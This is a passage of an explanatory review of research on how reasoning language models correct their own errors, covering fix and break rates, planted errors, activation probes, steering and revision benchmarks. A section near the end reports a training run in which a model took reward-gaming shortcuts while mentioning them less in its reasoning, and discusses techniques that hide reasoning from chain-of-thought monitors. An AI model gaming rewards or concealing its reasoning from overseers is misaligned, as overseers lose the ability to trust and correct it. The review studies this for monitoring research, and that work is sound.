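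These figures could hide a benefit, as could the earlier comparison of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. Suppose a model shifts its approach only when a solution has started badly, and shifting raises its chance of success from 5 to 20 percent. If solutions that start well succeed 90 percent of the time, the traces with a shift will look much worse, even though shifting helped. Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this bias, because some attempts start worse than others.

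The study is also a weak test of full reasoning models. Its mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens. In Kang and colleagues' data, R1-0528 used an average of about 2,200 tokens on MATH-500 before stating its first candidate answer. R1 scored only about 54 percent under the study's conditions. The appendix reports shifts in about 5 percent of R1's mathematics traces, but the main text gives at most 0.25 percent.

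In another experiment, the researchers triggered reconsideration themselves by asking the model the question again with an added sentence that began "Wait, we need to reconsider." Because this was a second query and not an interruption of the trace, the results are better evidence about prompting than about spontaneous correction. The table shows the results in mathematics, with fix and break rates calculated from the published counts.

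| Model | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 23.3% | 22.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 33.9% | 16.8% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 21.8% | 37.1% | 40.0% |

The smallest model gained 8.4 points, although it was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to fix a wrong one, because it started with twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started above 51 percent accuracy would have become less accurate.

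The smallest model gained most when it was uncertain, which the researchers measured by entropy. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In the fifth of mathematics traces with the highest entropy, accuracy rose by 15.4 points, compared with 5.8 in the rest. Part of the difference is again due to the starting point, since only 19.7 percent of the uncertain answers were right at first. After adjusting for the problem and for whether the first answer was right, the researchers found almost no link between entropy and accuracy on the second attempt. They did find a strong link in a smaller test with three other prompts, so it remains unclear how useful entropy is for deciding when to reconsider.

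### What a check after the answer contains

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, offer a reason why so many checks achieve nothing. They sorted about 277,500 reasoning steps, mostly from R1, into 17 kinds, with separate kinds for looking for an error, explaining why it happened and changing strategy as a result. R1's reflection consisted mostly of looking for errors.

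When R1 checked its initial answers, it corrected five wrong ones, all by changing the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. The checks mostly repeated the earlier reasoning, so they were likely to repeat its mistakes.

Chen and colleagues next took 62 cases in which one of the models had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut the trace after that answer and added instructions and examples asking for a richer reflection, in which the model had to identify the cause of the failure, consider what would have happened if it had proceeded differently, and adjust its strategy. This corrected 43 of the 62 answers, or 69 percent.

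The models could evidently solve many of these problems, but the experiment did not test how often they would succeed by simply trying again. It also used only answers known to be wrong. R1 was right in 96.3 percent of its MATH traces in this study. Even with 69 percent of the errors fixed, using the intervention after every answer would lower accuracy if it changed more than about 2.7 percent of the right answers to wrong ones. Nobody has measured how often it does that. Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2, a newer model, so their results for R1 and QwQ may not hold for later systems.

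### Recovery from planted errors

Reasoning models look much better when researchers disrupt a trace that was going well. The largest such test is by von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They used nine open-weight models and 600 mathematics problems that all nine had solved, along with smaller sets in science and logic. They cut each model's own trace at one of five points, from 10 to 90 percent of the way through, and changed it in one of seven ways:

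- a correct step by another model
- a paraphrase of the trace so far
- random characters
- a paragraph from Wikipedia
- a wrong step
- a false mathematical fact
- the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic

The model then continued the trace eight times, and the trace counted as robust if at least five continuations reached the right answer. Most models came close to a perfect score on most changes, though early disruptions lowered scores more than later ones, and the smallest model recovered least well. The two strongest models stayed above 99 percent even after up to five wrong steps with some of the models' own reasoning between the steps.

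Recovery made the traces longer. A wrong step lengthened them by 9 to 32 percent for eight of the models, but by about 390 percent for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Irrelevant text from Wikipedia lengthened them more, by at least 53 percent for every model and by 665 percent for the smallest.

In undisturbed traces, the models expressed doubt in about 15 percent of sentences. The share jumped after most disruptions and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing, however, removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the more confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8 percent of sentences. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though the content was still correct. This suggests that phrases such as "let me check" help models recover, although paraphrasing changes more than the amount of doubt.

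Reasoning models have also become better at finding errors. On a test of finding the first wrong step in a chain of thought, o3 scored 64 to 92 percent across five tasks, compared with 17 to 62 percent for GPT-4. Two versions of Qwen3-30B allow a closer comparison. The reasoning version found 51 percent of the errors in word sorting and the ordinary version found 3 percent, but in arithmetic both found about 76 percent.

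### How both results can hold

The two sets of studies count different events. In the problem about Eliza's wages, Llama corrected the overtime rate before calculating a total. Kang and colleagues' method would record this only as a correct first answer, not as a reflection. R1-0528 wrote an average of 9,200 tokens on AIME problems before its first candidate answer, enough for many such corrections. The study of shifts also misses many of them, since its annotation guide excluded minor fixes to arithmetic or algebra. Nobody has counted how many errors models correct before first stating an answer, so the low correction rates after that point may leave out much of the self-correction.

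Planted errors are also easier to correct than a model's own, as in Tsui's tests. In von Recum and colleagues' test, another model wrote the wrong step, which followed sound reasoning on a problem the tested model had already solved. A wrong first candidate answer usually comes from a problem the model finds difficult, so the model may lack the knowledge to do better.

When one model continued another's disrupted trace, recovery depended mostly on which model continued it. QwQ-32B recovered from 97 percent of the traces begun by the smallest model, while the smallest model recovered from only 67 percent of those begun by QwQ-32B. Recovery scores therefore partly measure the ability to solve the problem. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that models often gave the right final answer after a planted error had corrupted the trace. A right answer alone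 doesn't show whether the model repaired the error or ignored it and solved the problem again.

### When reflection saves attempts

When a model tries, fails and tries again within a trace, it can be seen as searching. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, asked when this search beats making the same number of independent attempts. They concluded that it depends on where in a failed solution the model locates the error.

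Suppose a solution has ten steps with two equally likely options at each, and only one sequence is right. Independent guessing takes 1,024 attempts on average. If the model can identify the first wrong step after each failure, it can keep everything before that step, switch to the other option, and reach the right sequence in at most 11 attempts. If it notices errors only in the second half, it may try one ending after another without discovering that its first step was wrong.

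In the theory, reflection lowers the score that determines how likely the model is to choose a step:

new score = original score − η × (number of times reflection has flagged the step)

With η = 0.7, each flag roughly halves the step's probability relative to the alternatives. Wolf and colleagues prove that the number of attempts needed then grows no faster than

nWm + (nW/(pη)) log(1/γ) + (1/p²) log(1/δ)

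apart from smaller logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of steps and W the number of options at each. The model may have to fail m times through the same wrong step before it can recognize it, and p is its chance of doing so after that. The base model gives a right next step a probability of at least γ, and δ is the accepted risk of failure. The bound grows in proportion to n, whereas the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially.

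The theory also implies that mistakenly confirming a wrong step, and so making it more likely, lowers the chance of a correct solution. Rejecting bad steps is safer than endorsing good ones, so models whose reflections mostly confirm earlier steps are a concern.

To compare the theory with a real model, Wolf and colleagues cut traces by a small distilled version of R1 at regular intervals, sampled many continuations from each point, and used the share that succeeded to estimate the model's chance of solving the problem from there. In successful traces, this chance generally rose. Most changes in it between one self-correction and the next were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. This fits the finding that few reflections matter, but it also shows that a rare one can decide the outcome. The measurements between corrections cover only successful traces, so they probably make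 reflection look better than it is.

The theory assumes that a model never resumes from a step it has already rejected, but Wolf and colleagues found that current models often do, and that these loops caused many of the failures. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović and colleagues similarly found that R1 kept returning to problem framings it had already explored, and that reasoning beyond a certain length could lower its accuracy.

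### Making a model continue with "Wait"

Soon after R1's release, *s1* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) introduced budget forcing, a method that prolongs reflection to try to get more out of it. When the model is about to end its trace, the word "Wait" is added so that it keeps reasoning. This needs no further training and gives direct control over how much computation a question receives.

Later tests suggest that adding "Wait" helps most when a model has lost track of the problem. Von Recum and colleagues disrupted reasoning traces on logic problems and added "Wait" immediately after each disruption, rather than at the end of the trace. When the disruption was the start of unrelated reasoning, inserted early in the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of robust traces by 20.5 percentage points. When the disruption was a wrong step, the gain was less than one point, partly because the models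 already recovered from most of these errors without it.

Budget forcing adds "Wait" where the model would otherwise stop reasoning, which is also where Kang and colleagues found few corrections. In their fine-tuned models, about one wrong candidate answer in twenty was followed by a right one. If forced checks worked only as well as spontaneous ones, they would fix about 5 percent of wrong answers. A model that is right 80 percent of the time would gain one percentage point, and it would lose that gain if the checks also changed 1.25 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

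## What internal signals a model has about its own errors

Budget forcing adds "Wait" after both right and wrong answers. A model could use its checks better if it had an internal signal that distinguished the two. Researchers can look for such a signal in the model's hidden activations and token probabilities, whether or not the model writes that something is wrong. For each token, every layer produces a vector of activations, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The network turns the last layer's vector into a probability for every possible next token, and the model writes a critique by sampling from those probabilities.

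### Reading correctness from the activations

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the sum s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Suppose a model had only two activations, 2 and −1, and the probe had weights of 0.8 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.4. The sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.7, and the probability would be 0.67. Training adjusts the probe's weights until right answers tend to get high probabilities and wrong answers low ones.

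Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on five models distilled from R1 and on QwQ-32B, using three sets of mathematics problems and a set of logic puzzles called KnowLogic. They split each trace where phrases such as "wait" or "double-check" marked a new line of reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each piece and labelled it right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. The probes predicted this label from the last layer's activations at the end of the piece. Some probes had a small extra layer, but many were purely linear and still worked well.

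Zhang and colleagues mainly measured the probe's AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. They also measured calibration error, the average difference between the probe's probabilities and the share of answers that were right. If a probe gives each answer in a group a 0.8 probability of being right and 70 percent of them are, the error for that group is 0.1.

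The table shows how well probes on the 8-billion-parameter R1-distilled Llama carried over to other tasks. Each cell gives the AUC, with the calibration error in parentheses.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

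Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On the harder AIME problems, some probes still ranked answers fairly well, but their probabilities were far off. A probe trained on AIME had a calibration error of only 0.10. This may be partly because about 77 percent of this model's intermediate answers on MATH were right, compared with 35 percent on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH would overestimate how often AIME answers are right. The accuracy gap can't be the whole explanation, because the KnowLogic probe had the largest error on AIME even though only 44 percent of its training answers were right.

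The paper's summary is slightly too favorable. It reports an AUC above 0.7 and a calibration error below 0.1 for every probe tested on the task it was trained for, but the detailed results include an AUC of 0.67 and calibration errors of up to 0.14. The best result, an AUC above 0.9 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME, is based on 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

These scores also pool answers to different questions, so a probe could do well by detecting hard questions rather than wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the Llama model's activations at earlier points in each piece of reasoning. After only a tenth of the piece, the probe predicted whether the coming answer would be correct with 65 percent accuracy. The model had written little by then that could be wrong, so the probe may have been detecting difficulty. Accuracy was 69 percent halfway through and 79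 percent at the end, which fits a signal about the answer itself. But always predicting "right" would score about 77 percent here, so accuracy is a poor measure of the signal's strength. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be a better test.

Probes on an ordinary Llama model did much worse on MATH than probes on the R1-distilled version. Training on long reasoning traces may therefore strengthen the signal, although the two models also made different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not settle where the signal comes from.

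### Stopping when the probe is confident

Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to end traces early, stopping the Llama model at the first intermediate answer whose probability exceeded a threshold. On MATH, a threshold of 0.9 saved 19 percent of tokens and left accuracy at 88.6 percent. A threshold of 0.85 saved 24 percent and lowered accuracy to 88.2 percent. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4 percent, compared with about 82.5 percent when the model stopped after a fixed number of answers and used a similar number of tokens.

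Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is right but don't use this information efficiently. Their finding that stopping early shortens reasoning without reducing accuracy supports this. But training that rewards only correct answers doesn't reward stopping early, so a model may keep checking a probably correct answer more because of its training than because it fails to use the signal. The Llama model learned by imitating R1's traces, and R1's reward for reasoning questions didn't penalize length.

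The probe also depended on external feedback, because its training labels came from an answer key. The experiment shows that an outside classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it in later layers or when generating later tokens.

### Entropy and confidence

The next-token probabilities provide a cheaper signal because they need no extra classifier. Confidence usually means the probability that the model gives to the tokens it wrote, often averaged over an answer. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability:

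H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens. If a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives both tokens 0.5, the entropy rises to 0.69.

Both measures concern the next token, so they can miss errors. A model can split its probability between "so" and "therefore" but assign a wrong formula a probability close to 1. Uncertainty can also mark a point where the reasoning could continue in several ways, which is not necessarily a mistake.

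In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's mathematics tests, high entropy was a weak sign of error. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of their smallest model's traces would have caught fewer than half of the wrong answers, and about one in five flagged answers would have been right. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which methods that used hidden activations tended to estimate uncertainty better than asking the model how confident it was.

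In a study of revision by open-weight models, Tianzhu Zhang tested whether a model's internal signals about its errors can be used to decide when to revise. A classifier received the model's confidence in its first answer, along with other features such as whether the answer was in the expected format, and either kept the answer or prompted the model to revise it.

| Model and test | First answer | Always revise | Classifier decides |
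|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

With the classifier, revision helped Qwen2.5-7B instead of harming it, but the Qwen coding model lost a gain of almost 28 points. Tianzhu Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records aren't enough to confirm in every case that the classifier was chosen without using the test data. The results also don't isolate the effect of confidence from that of the other features.

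### Raising and lowering reflection by steering

Probes and entropy show only that information is present. To test whether particular activations influence reflection, researchers can change them while the model writes. In steering, they add a fixed vector v to the activations h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever the vector represents, and a negative α weakens it. Tsui had already used this method to trigger corrections of planted errors.

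In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose that long traces help because reasoning models use them to simulate a conversation between perspectives that question and contradict one another. Before testing this with steering, they compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ with the ordinary Qwen model built from the same base, on 8,262 problems. After adjusting for the problem and for trace length, R1's traces were 34.5 percentage points more likely than V3's to pose and answer questions, and 21.3 points more likely to shift perspective. R1 did this more on harder problems, whereas Kang and colleagues found that most models restated their answers more often on easy ones.

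For the causal test, Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to get a vector for conversational text. This second network breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally has a recognizable meaning. Theirs had 32,768 features for layer 15 of the R1-distilled Llama. They chose a feature that responded to words such as "Oh!" and that a language model described as a marker of surprise, realization or acknowledgment. About two-thirds of the contexts that activated it were conversational.

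Adding the surprise feature at every token while the model solved 1,024 problems from the Countdown game raised accuracy from 27.1 percent to 54.8 percent (α = +10), and subtracting it lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent (α = −10). Each trace had about six more checks and nearly one more change of approach with positive steering. The surprise feature also helped much more than randomly chosen features did, so the gain did not come from disturbing the activations in an arbitrary direction.

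This is good evidence that a direction in the activations can cause more reflection and better answers, but weaker evidence that reflection explains the improvement. In the researchers' statistical model, checking, backtracking and two other problem-solving habits accounted for only about a fifth of the effect on accuracy. Negative steering removed about two checks and one change of approach per trace but lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points, so many of those reflections apparently contributed little. The steered model probably also wrote more, and the accuracy comparison doesn't control for length. Countdown is also well suited to this intervention, because a model can test each attempt with simple arithmetic and try again if it misses the target.

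The surprise feature isn't an error detector either. Kim and colleagues added it at every token, whether the preceding step was right or wrong. Steering made the model more likely to reconsider, and the game made it easy to recognize when reconsidering had worked.

When Kim and colleagues trained base models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only accuracy and correct formatting, conversational behavior increased even though it was not directly rewarded. Small Qwen and Llama models improved faster, especially early in training, if they were first fine-tuned on dialogues rather than monologues. According to an abstract by Kim, Evans and Lai (2026) on Google's research site, this worked even when the dialogues reached wrong solutions. Gandhi and colleagues had found the same with examples of checking and backtracking.

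These results don't require the idea of a "society". A language model identified the perspectives in each trace and rated their personalities. Kim and colleagues tested it on transcripts of human debates, and it estimated the number of speakers well. But each trace comes from one model and has no known number of speakers to check against, so success on debates doesn't prove that a trace contains distinct voices. The experiments fit a simpler account in which questions and objections make the reasoning model try more alternatives.

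### Why a signal is not a correction

To correct an error, a model needs some sign that its answer is wrong. That sign has to affect what it writes next, and the model then has to find the faulty step and produce a better one. The probe results concern only the first requirement. Tianzhu Zhang similarly distinguishes identifying a wrong answer from predicting a useful revision, since an uncertain answer may still be wrong after a second attempt.

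In the worked example from the arithmetic of revision, revising all 100 answers fixed two of the 20 wrong ones and broke four of the 80 right ones. Now suppose a detector flags 70 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones, and the model revises only those. On average, it fixes 1.4 of the 14 wrong answers it revises and breaks 0.8 of the 16 right ones, so accuracy rises by 0.6 points instead of falling by two. Even a perfect detector would add only two points, because the model fixes only a tenth of the wrong answers it revises. The flagged errors may also be harder to fix than average, which would make the gain smaller.

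An error signal is also more useful if it shows where the error is. In the ten-step example based on Wolf and colleagues' theory, knowing the first wrong step made the search far shorter than knowing only that the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' probe gives a score at the end of each piece of reasoning, but its labels refer to answers, so a low score doesn't indicate which step went wrong. The repair can also fail, as the bad fixes in Madaan and colleagues' experiments showed.

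### When the trace leaves out what the model does

Much of the evidence on self-correction comes from models' written reflections. These are useful only if they reflect the computation that determines the answer, and training can weaken that connection.

Google found an example by accident when, in one training run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which come from a small run that was not part of any production model.

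During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning traces, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning made the model mention shortcuts less often.

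The same problem could affect reflection, although a shortcut is different from a mistake in algebra. If training discouraged phrases such as "this is wrong", a model might write fewer of them but still detect as many errors. Training can also add reflective language that has little effect, for instance when a model learns from examples chosen partly for their reflective style, as R1 did.

A second problem is that a model may never write down some of its reasoning. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a technique called recurrent depth improved the model but would also make it reveal less of its thinking. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers. As Hashim (2026) explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about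 it?*, this limits how much reasoning a model can do in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and continues from there. With recurrent depth, the model runs some of its layers repeatedly before writing the next token, so it can do more steps without writing them down.

The reports don't establish how much of Astra's reasoning is hidden. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch article, describes the model's use of the technique as reportedly limited. It also quotes Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organization Redwood Research, who fears that OpenAI could greatly increase that use later. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the computational depth of current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*,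 a Chinese account of the dispute.

That account also applies to Raschka's (2026) argument in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that traces are getting shorter because stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. According to Astra's system card, the model's traces have become harder to monitor, but Raschka sees no evidence that recurrent depth is the cause.

Self-correction is difficult to study from traces because a fall in written corrections could mean fewer errors or more hidden repairs. A model with recurrent depth could compute a wrong intermediate result on one pass through its layers and replace it on the next, before writing anything. The trace would then contain only the right step, just as it would if the model had made no error.

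The ambiguity is likely to grow even without much recurrence. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its chain of thought. They call the measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies but expect more capable models to become harder to monitor.

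Probes and steering work on activations, so they can partly make up for less informative traces. However, they require access to a model's internals, which outside researchers have for R1 and its distilled versions but not for o3 or Astra.

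## What happens when a reasoning model is asked to revise a finished answer

A reasoning model has usually done some checking before it answers, so when a user asks it to check again, it has to find errors it missed the first time. Researchers can test this without access to a model's activations, so they have been able to include closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### RefineBench

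Most earlier tests of revision used mathematics or other tasks with one right answer. Lee and colleagues wanted to include the open-ended requests users often make. Their test, released in November 2025, has 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including 321 in mathematics, 185 in the humanities and social sciences, and 142 in law. The sources include the California bar exam, essay tests from South Korean universities, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions.

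Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no criteria, 9.9 on average. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers corrected it. GPT-4.1 judged every response against the checklist. Under the strict score, a response counts only if it meets all the criteria.

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns. In each turn after the first, they told the model to keep refining its response, or to stop if there was "absolutely nothing left to refine". In a second version, they instead gave the model a list of the criteria that its latest response had failed. The table gives strict scores for some of the models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are not reasoning models.

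| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, no feedback | Fifth turn, told what it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| o4-mini | 20.4% | 22.5% | 96.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 6.9% | 70.5% |
| R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

Without feedback, no model gained more than 2.6 points or lost more than 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain amounts to 18 problems, but the overall share of criteria it met fell slightly, from 72.5 percent at the start to 71.4 percent at the end. Longer reasoning raised its scores but did not speed up their improvement much from turn to turn.

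Reasoning models did slightly better at revising than ordinary ones. The reasoning version of Qwen3-30B rose from 16.0 to 17.4 percent, while the ordinary version fell from 20.9 to 19.3 percent. The clearest gains were in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0, or about 11 and 7 of the 142 problems.

Lee and colleagues capped reasoning models at 10,000 tokens, which may have held some of them back. In Kang and colleagues' study, R1-0528 wrote almost that many on AIME problems before its first candidate answer. GPT-5 completed more problems than GPT-4.1 on the first turn but met only 53.4 percent of all criteria, compared with GPT-4.1's 67.9 percent. We would expect this pattern if the cap cut off some of GPT-5's responses, leaving little or nothing to grade.

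The judge, GPT-4.1, is another source of error. It agreed with human experts on 90 percent of a sample of criteria, and one mistaken "no" is enough to fail a response under the strict score. The scores above 90 percent with feedback suggest that it rarely rejected good responses, so its errors were probably more often a mistaken "yes" than a mistaken "no".

### Whether the model knows what to fix

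R1's rise from 8.1 to 91.4 percent shows that it can revise an answer well when told what is missing. To test how much of the difficulty lies in identifying what is missing, Lee and colleagues showed two models the full checklist from the second turn on, without saying which criteria they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8 percent by the fifth turn, and Llama 3.1 70B, which had stayed below 5 percent, reached 48.2 percent.

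Giving Gemini the criteria raised its score by 44.5 points over the result without feedback, and telling it which ones it had failed added another 18.9. Finding faults was a bigger obstacle than repairing them, mostly because Gemini lacked the criteria for judging its answer. It could apply them fairly well once it had them.

Part of this gain may come from information that isn't in the question. Under the drafting instructions, checklist criteria should test for a specific element, piece of knowledge or intermediate conclusion, so a criterion can give away part of the solution. Experts judged 96.1 percent of a sample of criteria appropriate for grading, but a model may be unable to infer even an appropriate criterion from the question, in which case it can't find the omission by rereading its answer. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, a fair test would also give the model the checklist when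 it first answers the question. Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison, so we don't know how much of the gain depended on revision.

Some models also fail when given much more information about the error. In the same test, the smallest R1-distilled model reached only 22.7 percent after feedback on what it had missed. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters even stronger help. Each model received its wrong solution and the right answer, wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer, and then retried the question with only the hint.

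Accuracy rose by 4.4 points on average, and the three reasoning models gained no more than the ordinary ones. Longer hints tended to come with smaller gains, and they often repeated themselves or invented continuations of the problem. The gain is even less impressive because the models retried only the questions they had got wrong. Accuracy therefore could not fall, and a retry without a hint might have fixed some of the answers too. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that fails when it can see the right answer will also fail when it can't. That goes slightly too far, because writing a useful hint without revealing the answer is a different skill from correcting a solution.

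Larger models can also struggle to use feedback. *CCTU* (2026) tests tool use under complex constraints and gives models detailed feedback about their violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4 percent of its errors, but o3 corrected only 18.6 percent. R1's 91.4 percent, achieved with good feedback when the fix was mostly to add missing content, may therefore not carry over to tasks where every change has to respect several constraints at once.

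### R1's later turns

Lee and colleagues also tracked how R1's results changed from one turn to the next. Between the first and second turns, 42.7 percent of cases stayed right, 53.3 percent stayed wrong, 2.6 percent went from right to wrong and 1.4 percent went from wrong to right. They call these cases responses, but they must be checklist items, because 45.3 percent were right at first, which is close to the 44.8 percent of criteria that R1 met and far from its strict score of 8.1 percent.

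The break rate is therefore 2.6/45.3, or 5.7 percent, and the fix rate is 1.4/54.7, or 2.6 percent. At this starting accuracy, revision helps only if the fix rate is more than 0.83 times the break rate, and here it was 0.45 times. The next turn was much worse:

| Step | Criteria met before | Fix rate | Break rate | Criteria met after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to second turn | 45.3% | 2.6% | 5.7% | 44.1% |
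| Second to third turn | 44.1% | 14.5% | 43.3% | 33.1% |

If the rates had stayed constant, as in Yang and colleagues' theory, R1 would have met 43.0 percent of the criteria after the third turn. Its actual score was about ten percentage points lower and changed little in the last two turns. The strict score barely changed during the drop, so on balance the losses were in responses that were already incomplete. Lee and colleagues don't explain the sudden drop. R1 may sometimes have returned a comment or a partial rewrite, which would fail every criterion that only the earlier version met.

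R1 also reasoned much less when it revised, with the average number of reasoning tokens falling by 69.7 percent after the first turn. Words associated with self-correction and verification became much rarer. In one example about throwing balls into boxes at random, R1 tries several approaches in the first turn and uses phrases such as "Wait, actually". By the third turn, it reviews its existing solution, concludes that it is complete and correct, and makes no substantive changes.

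R1's reduced reasoning in the second turn helps explain its low fix rate, since the model apparently put little effort into finding another solution. The prompt may have contributed by offering the option to stop. Less reasoning does not explain why R1 no longer met 43 percent of the criteria it had met before.

### Tasks where a second look helps

Stav and colleagues found better results in June 2026, especially on satisfiability problems, whose answers are easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66 percent of the errors on these problems across five models. The researchers also tested revision on BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

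We can calculate fix and break rates from their published counts. The table compares Gemini Pro, which is a reasoning model and the strongest of the five, with the range for the other four (Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite). The Gemini Pro results come from a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, except on Humanity's Last Exam, where the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

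| Test | Gemini Pro, accuracy before | Gemini Pro, fix rate | Gemini Pro, break rate | Others, fix rate | Others, break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 50–74% | 0–6% |
| BBEH, open-ended | 80.9% | 9% | 0.5% | 14–24% | 7–25% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3.5% | 11–27% | 8–38% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 10–19% | 52–77% |

Gemini Pro rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one on the first three tests, so its accuracy could rise slightly even when it was already high. On Humanity's Last Exam, the other models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. They had initially answered only 10 to 17 percent of the questions correctly, so many of those right answers may have been lucky guesses. Their accuracy still rose because they had so many wrong answers to fix.

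Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily a solver can check an answer to each BBEH task. Gains tended to be larger on tasks rated easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). In Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored lower as a result. The researchers did not compare revision with answering again from scratch, so some of the gains could come from a second attempt rather than from checking the first.

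Results on medical questions were also mixed. In *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?*, Zhan, Cui and Zhang (2026) found that GPT-4o gained one point on American licensing-exam questions but lost 1.8 points on questions about research abstracts. It accepted its first answer without revision in over 85 percent of cases on each test.

Self-refinement can fail even when answers are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player has to make 24 from four given numbers using arithmetic, so checking a solution takes only a few calculations. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that R1's accuracy in this game fell from 84.7 to 52.0 percent after one round of Self-Refine. The model corrected a third of its wrong answers but replaced 45 percent of its right answers with wrong ones.

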